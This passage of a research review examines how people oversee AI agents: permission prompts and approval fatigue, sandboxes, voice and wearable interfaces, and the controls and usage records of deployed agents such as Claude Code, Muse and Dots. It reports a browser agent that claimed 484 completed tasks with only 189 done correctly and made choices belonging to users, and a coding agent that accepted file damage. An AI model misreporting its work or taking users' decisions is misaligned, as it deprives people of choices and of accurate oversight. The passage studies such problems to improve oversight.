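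How visible the harm was probably matters more. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary words, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". Anthropic's testers saw a command and had to read it closely to notice that it was dangerous. They were also trying to finish a coding task, whereas Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants had good reason to expect more of it, while Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among many harmless ones.

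The participants also differed. People who test software may have learned to click through technical prompts, while people outside the industry may read an agent's requests because they are unfamiliar. The difference in the actions requested should have had the opposite effect, since a clearly dangerous command is a stronger reason to refuse than an unwanted lounge pass, but it evidently mattered less than the other differences.

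The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. Supervising a coding agent for hours is more like what Anthropic's testers did, while reviewing a few errands is closer to what Yan's participants did.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others about agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

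Three-quarters of respondents said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. For deletion, 69% said they were less likely to allow it than other requests, and 23% said they would never allow it. These are self-reports, and people may be less careful in practice. Approval rates in real use are very high, but that alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests are harmless.

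Fatigue also leads people to remove the checks. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a contributing cause was that users had switched off prompts. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python".

Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a standing rule for that recipient and ask the user to confirm it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may show fatigue rather than a stable preference. Asking for confirmation is better than changing the rule silently, but a user who has stopped reading prompts may confirm the new rule without reading it. It would be safer to propose only narrow rules for actions that the user can undo.

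### Fewer prompts

A sandbox can remove many prompts because the agent doesn't have to ask about actions inside it. Anthropic reports that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, a figure that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* repeats.

Making actions reversible can remove more permission prompts. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the person accepts them. The agent could then delete the "old-data" folder without asking, and the folder would still exist if the person rejected the deletion at the end. The system asks when the agent tries to open files outside the project, because reading a secret can't be undone.

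On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 responses from the user with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed almost all the tasks either way. In 11 other tasks, a routine command secretly damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten. With it, Claude Code received a list of changed files after each command and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the task, leaving the user to reject it in the final review. A program played the user throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the damage, though the trials of action records suggest that they would often miss it.

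Yan's results don't show that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. Automated review reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10, yet people blocked slightly less overreach. Fatigue may not have set in within 11 minutes, so reducing prompts could help more in long sessions.

### Grouping by risk

A designer can allow low-risk actions without a prompt, group moderate-risk ones for review, and keep individual prompts for actions such as permanent deletion. People seem to make such distinctions. Nearly everyone in the survey by Salerno and colleagues was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of access, and 82% were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled environment.

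*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming an agent's work at points during a task with confirming it only at the end. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants, who came from a university community, preferred confirming during the task. None of these studies measured whether people catch more bad actions when a prompt groups actions by risk, and a group of ten requests could make a bad one easier to miss.

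### Stating the consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on the content of permission prompts. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine, but the agent has built the file from the full invoice records. The user can't tell this from the prompt unless it includes information about the earlier steps.

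Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. In the unsafe scenarios, someone had deliberately misled the agent, but a reviewer would face much the same problem if the agent had misunderstood the instruction.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
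| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further eight points, though the true effect could plausibly range from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. The statement didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as people approved seven of 30 such requests with either the log or the statement. For "old-data", a useful statement might be "This deletes 340 files, including 12 that have no other copy." The software would have to establish those facts itself, because an agent that has misunderstood the folder would probably write a reassuring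 description of it.

Better prompts also take more time. At these speeds, judging 50 short descriptions would take about 14 minutes, and judging 50 statements of consequences would take about 28. People also found the longer prompts more demanding. Detailed prompts are therefore more practical when there are fewer of them.

Earlier research on security warnings also supports changing both the number and the content of prompts. Hossain and colleagues cite studies showing that few people noticed or understood the permission screens on Android phones, and that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs look familiar. A large field study of browser warnings found that their effectiveness depended strongly on their design. People do heed some warnings, but a designer can't assume that a new one will work just because it contains the right information.

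### Adding friction

A prompt can also slow approval down, for example by making the person type the folder's name or wait a few seconds before the "Allow" button works. Experiments with AI advice found that making people think before they accept it can reduce overreliance, but none of the trials described here tested this on an agent's permission prompts. The evidence from Hossain and colleagues is indirect, because the people who took longer also had more to read.

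Claude Code adds strong friction to a few actions. For example, Anthropic explains that auto mode is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed handles deletions similarly, asking why the agent proposes a deletion and preferring to delete by hand if the reason is good. This gives the developer another chance to notice that the folder is the wrong one.

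People may turn off a check that slows them down too often. These checks are better suited to rare, irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a folder, than to the dozens of ordinary commands in a coding session.

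## Trials of voice, gaze, screen and wearable interfaces

A permission prompt on a screen is little use to someone who is carrying shopping, talking to a friend or unable to see it. A *multimodal* interface combines several channels, such as speech, pointing, gaze, sound and a camera. It can help people say what they mean, notice what the system is doing while they attend to something else, and stop the system without using a keyboard. Each channel also adds its own errors, because microphones and eye trackers pick up words and glances that people didn't mean as commands.

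### Speech and pointing

In *"Put-That-There"* (1980), Richard Bolt of MIT demonstrated a system that let a seated user move coloured shapes on a wall-sized screen by talking and pointing. When the user said "that", the system checked which shape they were pointing at, and when they said "there", it checked the location. The system needed both speech and pointing because the word "that" doesn't identify a shape, and pointing at a shape doesn't specify whether to move, copy or delete it.

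Sharon Oviatt later studied how people combine speech with a pen, often while working with maps. In *Ten Myths of Multimodal Interaction* (1999), she warned that people don't combine channels just because a system lets them. In one of her studies, only about a fifth of commands used both speech and pen, mostly to say where something was or should go. The pen stroke often came before the words, so a system that checks the pen's position only when the user says "that" may choose the wrong object. In a 2004 study by Oviatt and her colleagues, people used both channels for 59% of commands in the easiest tasks and 75% in the hardest. Designers should therefore offer several channels without requiring people to use them together.

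GazePointAR, a recent successor to Bolt's system, uses gaze, pointing and the earlier conversation to work out what a spoken "it" or "this" refers to. It still needs a trigger phrase, because a user's gaze doesn't show whether they are talking to the assistant or to a friend.

### Getting an assistant's attention by looking at it

Most voice assistants use a *wake word*, such as "Alexa", to tell when someone is talking to them. A more sensitive detector misses fewer commands but reacts more often to ordinary conversation. In *Beyond Activation*, Ma, Zhang and Ishiguro (2026) tried gaze instead. Their *augmented reality* headset, which overlays images on the wearer's surroundings, showed a 20-centimetre character beside the work area. The character started listening once the wearer had looked at it for long enough, and showed its status by changing pose and glowing.

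The length of the look required to start the assistant is also a compromise, since a short look starts it by accident and a long one wastes time. The 25 participants chose their own settings, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.8 seconds. Each then planned a trip with a researcher and had to switch between the assistant, the researcher and printed materials.

Participants tried to speak to the assistant 496 times. It was listening when they began in 467 of those attempts. They spoke too soon in six, and in the other 23 the assistant had already stopped listening. Sixteen of the 25 participants made this last mistake at least once. They had looked away to read or think, so they couldn't see the character's glow disappear when it stopped listening. The assistant closed the microphone one second after a participant looked away without having spoken, or about three and a half seconds after the last words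 it detected. Ma and colleagues suggest signalling the end of listening with a sound, a vibration or a mark at the edge of the wearer's view.

The assistant also started once when nobody wanted it to, and three times it was still listening when the participant turned to speak to the researcher. These low counts don't give an error rate, because nobody counted the stray glances that could have started it. The headset displayed a cursor where it estimated the wearer was looking, which may have helped people aim. The study had no wake-word condition, so it can't show that gaze is better than a wake word.

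The headset muted its microphone while the assistant was talking so the assistant wouldn't hear itself, which meant participants couldn't interrupt a reply by voice. This limitation matters more for control than for starting a conversation. A voice interface with this limitation needs another way for users to stop the agent if the agent spends money.

### Letting an assistant watch but not speak

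Many proactive assistants have one activity setting that controls both how much they may observe and how far they may intervene. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) presents SpotMe, a browser assistant that separates the two.

The design of SpotMe began with a study in which a researcher secretly played the assistant while 14 people explored a public dashboard about fatal police use of force. The researcher offered help 70 times, and participants accepted it 38 times. SpotMe's eight kinds of help, such as correcting a misread figure or suggesting what to look at next, came from the successful offers. The other offers showed that even useful help can come at a bad time or be something the assistant should have asked about first.

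Every 15 seconds, SpotMe reviews the previous 30 seconds of screenshots, user speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. A language model then chooses whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or help directly. It weighs much the same considerations as Horvitz's model, but in words instead of numbers. Users can switch off each sensor and each kind of help. They can also limit SpotMe's initiative, so that it may only ask, or may never speak unprompted. Ordinary software enforces this limit if the model's choice exceeds it.

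Sixteen people used SpotMe on the same dashboard, reviewed its decisions, and then chose the settings they would want on their own computer. Seven allowed direct assistance, four allowed the assistant only to ask, two chose silence, and three said their choice would depend on the situation. Nine kept every sensor on, but four of those nine lowered the assistant's initiative.

These people wanted SpotMe to talk less but keep watching. One wanted it to be able to "detect what I need" but preferred to explore alone first. Another wanted it to follow silently so that it would already have the context when asked for help. A third would silence it during a meeting with teammates and read its observations afterwards.

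However, sensing was unusually harmless in this study because the dashboard was public and participants worked by remote control on a researcher's computer, with none of their own files or messages on the screen. People might switch off more sensors at home. The participants' choices after a single 90-minute session are good evidence that the two settings can differ, but they are a weak guide to what people would choose over months of use.

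SpotMe also has an audit panel that lists some of its decisions to stay silent, with the evidence and a reason for each. Before seeing the panel, some participants mistook silence for a delay, and one wondered, "why is it taking so long?" Afterwards, they understood that the assistant had been deciding whether to speak. All 16 participants said that seeing these decisions helped them understand the assistant.

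The panel also let people object to particular decisions. One participant accepted one silence but responded to another with "Don't stay silent next time." Another switched SpotMe from helping directly to asking first, partly because they could check later what it had held back. But since everyone saw the panel before choosing their settings, the study can't show that the panel changed those choices. The model's explanations of its own decisions may also be inaccurate, and five participants couldn't tell how it got from a mouse movement to a conclusion such as "this person is confused".

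Showing people what the sensors picked up could give them the extra task of helping the assistant understand. One participant began highlighting text "on purpose" because SpotMe looked for clicks. Another expected to have to scroll and click more deliberately with the microphone off, and thought this sounded tiring.

### Pausing at choices a person can't see

Sighted people can watch a browser agent and notice when it passes over something they would have liked, but blind people usually can't. For *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary browser agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week and collected 576 requests that it could in principle have carried out. The agent reported completing 484 of them but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the rest, it had made a choice that belonged to the user. For example, one person asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and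 the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. When the researchers discussed a selection of tasks with the participants, they found that in 95% of such cases the participants hadn't known there was a choice.

Morae is a version of that agent which pauses for these choices. At each step, a model generates questions about the task, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers them from the page. If it finds a real choice, it checks whether it has enough information for the user to decide. If not, the agent collects more, such as flavours and ratings, before pausing. It then creates a short form with headings and buttons that the user can navigate with a *screen reader*, software that reads a page aloud. Different sounds indicate clicking, typing, a finished action and a pause for an answer.

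The researchers tested the pauses on 256 tasks, half of which required one. On those that did, Morae paused at the right step 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time. Morae completed fewer of the other tasks than Operator did, 44.8% compared with 55.5%. About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early.

Morae scored slightly higher overall, at 55.2% against 53.1%, but this result depends on the mix of tasks. At these rates, Morae does better only if more than about 42% of tasks involve a choice for the user. In the field study, 32% of feasible requests were known to involve one, although nobody checked for hidden choices in the tasks the agent left unfinished. Counting successes also gives a lost choice the same weight as a failed task, but many users wouldn't consider them equally bad.

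Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each of three agents. Morae is based on TaxyAI, which ran on the same model, GPT-4o, but without the pauses.

| Average per person | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Completion time | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |

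All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it was the slowest. The pauses probably explain much of the improvement in choices, but Morae had other advantages. Operator showed its work as streamed pictures of a remote browser, which a screen reader can't read, and neither of the other agents had Morae's sounds. Participants differed in how often they wanted to be asked. One was happy to let the agent continue but thought other blind users might want more pauses because they find it harder to monitor the agent.

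Pausing helps with choices that the agent can find on a page, but objects in a room require a different kind of initiative. In *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) filmed a blind woman looking for a stain on a blanket, first with a voice agent that could see through her phone's camera and then with an experienced human volunteer. The volunteer started new actions in response to what appeared on the camera, but the agent did not. The study closely compares two short recordings, so it can't show how often agents fail this way. The researchers also question whether an agent should copy everything a human helper does, since whoever starts an action also decides what deserves attention.

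### Wearable assistants that start the conversation

Smart glasses and headsets can offer help away from a desk, where a badly timed interruption may come during a conversation or while someone is crossing a road. Three systems from 2025 use different methods to time their help.

*Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on how to offer help. The Google prototype may offer help when the wearer pauses or keeps looking at something. A language model uses an image of the scene to choose one of three formats: a list of options, a yes-or-no question, or just an icon if the need is obvious and little is at stake. It also chooses whether to use sound, a display or both. Other software then decides how the wearer can answer. It turns off voice replies in noisy places and relies on gaze or nods instead. When a question is audio only, it turns off gaze replies because there is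 nothing to look at.

The design draws on a workshop with 12 Google employees and on the preferences of 40 people for 48 imagined situations, such as reading a menu or commuting. Ten of the 12 workshop participants suggested hand gestures, and one liked nodding because nobody would notice. In a trial, ten people felt that the system took less effort than an assistant they had to address by voice, and they preferred it. But the researchers entered some of the context into the prototype by hand, such as how urgent a situation was and how familiar the task was.

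*ProMemAssist* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) delivers its messages by voice and times them around the wearer's *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. The glasses recognise objects and speech, and the software estimates which of them the wearer is still thinking about. It then weighs the value of each possible message against the risk of making the wearer forget something else, and delivers the message, holds it for later or drops it. In the researchers' example, someone setting a table leaves a wine bottle near the edge, and a friend then asks how many eggs are in the fridge. The system holds its warning about the bottle until the wearer has finished counting.

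Twelve people did tasks such as setting a table and packing for a trip, using both ProMemAssist and a version in which a language model chose when to speak. ProMemAssist spoke more selectively, and people engaged with it more and reacted badly less often. This supports the timing method, although the software can only estimate the contents of working memory from what the camera and microphone detect. Waiting can also be dangerous, since the bottle in the example could have fallen in the meantime.

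*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the more basic problem of when smart glasses should take pictures. A camera that runs all day uses too much power, but one that takes few pictures misses moments when the wearer needs help, especially when they are moving. ProAgent keeps lower-power sensors on, such as those for motion and location, and uses them to decide when to take more pictures. A model then judges whether help is worthwhile and can look up information before offering it. For instance, the glasses might show or announce when the next bus is due as the wearer approaches a bus stop.

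In tests on recorded data, ProAgent predicted when people needed help up to 27.7% more accurately than earlier methods and had up to 20.5% fewer false detections. In a study with 20 people, 85% were satisfied and willing to use it every day. These results are encouraging, but the accuracy and false-detection figures come from the best comparisons, and willingness after a trial doesn't show that people would still be wearing the glasses a month later.

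The problem of timing isn't solved. *MemoProAgent* (2026) describes a test in which a model watches first-person video and has to give a reminder based on something from the wearer's past. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded 96% of the time when it received the right memory at the right moment. Without the timing it succeeded 38% of the time, and without the memory 15%. The trials of suggestions in text and code found that a pause alone is a poor sign that someone wants help. A camera gives an assistant many more ambiguous signs to interpret.

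### Giving an agent tasks through glasses

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use email, a calendar and a browser. The wearer starts each task by voice. Someone can look at a book and say "add this to my cart", and the camera shows the agent which book they mean, much as the user's pointing arm identified objects in Bolt's system.

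Twelve people did four tasks in a laboratory, such as turning a receipt into a note, using three systems. VisionClaw is an AI agent on glasses with a camera. The second system was the same agent on a phone without a camera, and the third was a pair of glasses that could answer questions but left the person to do the rest on a phone. VisionClaw was 13% to 37% faster on average, but the only statistically significant differences between pairs of systems involved the glasses without an agent. VisionClaw failed seven of 48 tasks, compared with five for the phone agent and one for the glasses without an agent, though these differences could be due to chance. VisionClaw did worst on the receipt task, succeeding 58% of the time, mostly because the camera misread small print.

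Four of the researchers then wore the system in their daily lives and used it 555 times. They found it calmer than a phone because they could brush their teeth or walk while the agent worked. They trusted it with minor tasks but still checked purchases and important emails on a screen. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed without telling them. SpotMe's users had a similar problem before they saw the audit panel, because silence can mean too many things. People who build a system are unusually patient with it and good at guessing what went wrong, so other users might cope less well.

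### Checking by ear

Each voice command to VisionClaw led to 3.2 tool calls on average and 27 at most. At 15 words per step and 150 words a minute, reading those 27 steps aloud would take about two minutes and 40 seconds. The listener can't glance back at an earlier step and has to remember two prices to compare them. A ten-second summary is easier to follow but, like a written one, can leave out details such as the $15 audio guide.

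Many people who use screen readers listen at high speed and jump between headings and links instead of hearing a page from start to finish. One participant in the Morae field study lost track when a page had many fields, and asked for a list of unfinished items to review. A written list is therefore important because people can move around in it by eye or by ear, which a spoken summary on a pair of glasses usually doesn't allow.

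In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students, to judge an AI system's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, participants said how they would handle a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI and check its work in 59% of the 392 cases, to do without it in 29%, and to hand the task over completely in 12%. When they gave the system one of the two highest trust ratings, they still chose to keep some control in 79% of cases.

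This is only partly reassuring, because promising to check takes no effort, and the participants never handed over a real task or faced consequences for their answers. Their willingness to delegate also grew during the session. With each video, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22%, or roughly threefold between the first video and the seventh. The increase is uncertain, and learning, growing comfort or tiredness could all explain it. But trust showed no similar trend, so a designer who monitors only trust ratings might not notice that people are becoming less careful.

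Some participants also saw a diagram of the people, objects and actions that the answer depended on, and could edit it. They were more inclined to delegate, but their willingness to delegate matched their trust no more closely. As with the green ticks in the trials of action records, making an answer easier to inspect may make people more comfortable without improving their judgment of it.

### Bystanders

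Only the wearer can turn off a sensor, even when it picks up other people. One SpotMe participant wanted the system to ignore private conversation if their husband came into the room while the microphone was on. The system would then have to decide what is private, and it would have to process the conversation to do so.

The gaze-activated headset partly protects other people's privacy, because it sends the wearer's speech to the remote service only while the assistant is listening. But only the wearer could see the assistant's character, so the other person couldn't tell when it was listening. The researchers also didn't measure how much of the other person's speech the microphone picked up. ProAgent uses its camera only occasionally to save power, which also reduces the number of pictures it takes of other people, but its microphone can keep running.

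Agents increase the privacy risk to bystanders because they can act on what they record. The VisionClaw researchers limited their everyday trial to themselves, partly for privacy reasons. They say a bystander may now worry that "that person's AI might be identifying and searching me", but they didn't ask any bystanders. None of these trials tested a control for people who aren't wearing the device. A light or sound would tell bystanders that the device is recording, but it wouldn't let them refuse.

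### Choosing a channel

No trial compared all these channels on the same task, so the following table combines their findings with some judgement.

| Channel | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Open-ended requests and corrections when the person's hands are busy | Noisy or very quiet places, private details, long lists |
| Pointing or gaze | Showing which object or place the person means, or whom they are addressing | Approving anything serious, since people look at things for many reasons |
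| Nod or small gesture | Answering a minor yes-or-no question in company | Payments, because people also nod in conversation |
| Sound or vibration | Signalling that a step has finished, failed or stopped for an answer | Explaining what went wrong |
| Camera | Identifying an object so that the person needn't describe it | Small print, such as a receipt |
| Written list | Comparing options and checking prices, recipients or a long series of steps | Use while walking or cooking |
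| Button | Stopping the agent, paying, deleting | People whose hands are full or who can't easily press it |

The table leaves out shared control through brain signals or a joystick, which doesn't work by requests and answers.

A single task can use several of these channels. The ticket buyer might look at a museum poster and say "two of those for Saturday", then put the phone away until a tone signals that the agent needs an answer. The phone would then show an itemised total, including the audio guide, above a button marked "Pay $75". The buyer can read this in a few seconds, and is much less likely to press the button by accident than to nod at a friend and have the nod mistaken for approval. The stop button should be as easy to find, and should work even while the agent is talking.

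## Controls and usage records of deployed agents

Most of the trials tested one control at a time, often in a prototype. Companies combine several controls in the agents they sell and can collect usage records from large numbers of people.

### Six interface patterns

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 publicly available agent systems for interface features that a regulator could require, much as several countries require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails. It groups the features into six patterns.

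| Pattern | What it gives the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible plans and actions | A step-by-step account of what the agent is doing and why | The stated reasons may not match how the model reached its decision |
| Transfer of control | A way to pause the agent or take over | An action may be half finished when the user steps in |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive pages, such as a bank's, where the agent also collects less information | People can watch without paying attention |
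| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it must ask | Rules can be ambiguous, and an agent might nudge people towards approval |
| Editable memory | A way to read, correct and delete what the agent has stored about them | Developers can bury it in a settings menu |
| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in isolation, and whether the isolation is intact | A poor measure could make a broken sandbox look healthy |

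Showing an agent's steps makes a product easier to use, so developers already have a reason to do it. Few show whether a sandbox is intact, so Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators start there, and also require the popular features in case a developer later removes one for convenience or under commercial pressure. They established which controls exist but didn't test whether those controls help, and they recommend studying the effects on users before relying on any of them.

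### Muse and Dots

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are personal agents for the general public, launched three weeks apart in September 2026. Each agent has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working while the user is away.

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots can both start work that nobody requested. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details the user mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that users can adjust how proactive Muse is. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

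Separate software checks the actions of both Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Sentinel treats reading and writing as separate permissions and can put a time limit on them, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). A user can therefore let Muse read email without letting it send any. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar design for Dots, in which the user sets Custom Rules and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

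Meta's page and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explain how users limit or stop the agents. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) and GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) add details from the companies about logins and payments.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
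| Needs approval | Sensitive actions, such as sending an email, and every purchase | Using a saved login, and purchases through ChatGPT Wallet |
| Logins | Muse uses stored passwords without seeing them | With the password manager 1Password, the model doesn't see the password |
| Payments | A card number that works only once | A token replaces the card details, and the user checks the total and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan |
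| Ways to limit or stop it | Change its access to a service or disconnect the service | Set what it may do alone, or pause it at any time |

These approvals differ in how much they cover. Muse needs a new approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. Approving a login for a dot covers more, because the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Someone who lets a dot sign in to a museum's website to look up an old booking may leave it able to change that booking later. Hiding the password keeps the model from leaking it, but an agent that is already signed in doesn't need the password to do harm. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI also warns that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

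Different ways of stopping the agents have different effects. Disconnecting an email account prevents Muse from sending more email, but it wouldn't necessarily end a task on a public website. Meta's launch page doesn't mention a pause button, though Muse may have one.

The approval at checkout may not last, since Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that by 2 December Wallet was also available to American subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Meta's page describes Sentinel's design but gives no figures on how often it stops harmful actions or harmless ones, so the page isn't evidence of how well Sentinel works. The most detailed usage records are for a coding agent.

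### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and from its API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. On the API, Anthropic can see only separate tool calls, and it sampled nearly a million of them. Claude sorted the records into categories because privacy restrictions prevented the researchers from reading them.

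In Claude Code, a *turn* starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts it. With *full auto-approval*, the agent works without permission prompts.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, among people with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

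Anthropic concludes that people stop approving each action as they gain experience, and instead monitor the agent and step in when necessary. But part of the rise in auto-approval may occur because the most experienced users were readier to auto-approve from the beginning. The records cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February was a heavy user, averaging about five sessions a day.

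Claude also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
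| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Asking more questions on harder tasks is a good sign, but the count doesn't show whether Claude asked the right ones. CollabLLM also learned to ask more questions, including more unnecessary ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and that features such as plan mode may affect the count.

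On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users. Both percentages are upper limits because Claude sometimes counted a person who wasn't directing the agent, such as someone whose message the agent was moderating. If that mistake is more common in simple tasks, the real gap is smaller.

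Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But if irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which leaves many long tasks with none and some with several.

### Do more interruptions mean closer supervision?

The rise in interruptions from 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced users could mean that Claude makes more mistakes or that users notice more of them. Suppose Claude makes a mistake in 20% of a new user's turns, and the user stops a quarter of those, or 5% of all turns. An experienced user could reach 9% by stopping 45% of the same number of mistakes, which would leave 11% of turns with a mistake that nobody stops. The user could also reach 9% by giving Claude harder tasks, on which it makes mistakes in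 36% of turns, and still stopping only a quarter of them. That would leave 27% of turns with a mistake that nobody stops. Anthropic didn't measure the mistakes that people let pass, so its records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The reasons for interrupting don't show which explanation is right. An interruption to correct the agent is consistent with both, and people who interrupt because they have enough help aren't responding to a mistake. Anthropic also reports the reasons for all users together, so it isn't clear whether they change with experience. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the agent's errors account for at least some interventions.

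The change in settings probably matters too, because someone who approves each action can correct Claude by refusing, while someone who auto-approves has to interrupt. But this can't easily explain the whole rise in interruptions. An increase in auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would by itself raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns only if people interrupted about 21% of turns with auto-approval and 1% without it. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so harder tasks or closer attention probably contributed.

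The AI news site The Decoder was more skeptical than Anthropic and reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, which may include turns they watched step by step and turns they didn't watch at all.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against laws requiring a person to approve every action. The trials of permission prompts support that position better than the interruption rates do. Anthropic also thinks it is too early to mandate particular kinds of interaction, whereas Feng and colleagues want regulators to start doing so. Their positions are closer than they appear, because most of the six patterns would require developers to provide a control without requiring people to use it at every step.

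### Approval, rejection and bypass rates

In its August 2026 article on automated review, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the tool presents. Anthropic takes these rates as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex but examine plans more closely.

The rates alone don't establish either point. If 3% of the requested actions are unwanted, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. A plan also contains many decisions. If it has 16, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, they will object to something in 39% of plans without reviewing each decision any more carefully. The experiment in which 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands is much better evidence of careless approval.

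The 97% also excludes prompts that people have switched off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, and many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run any Python program.

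Bypassing the checks can be reasonable, for example when the agent runs on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it. Anthropic doesn't report how many people do this. A designer who tests a prompt only on people who see it will overestimate the protection it provides. If a prompt catches 60% of unwanted actions when it is shown, and a quarter of otherwise similar sessions skip it, it catches 45% overall.

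### Harm in flagged sessions

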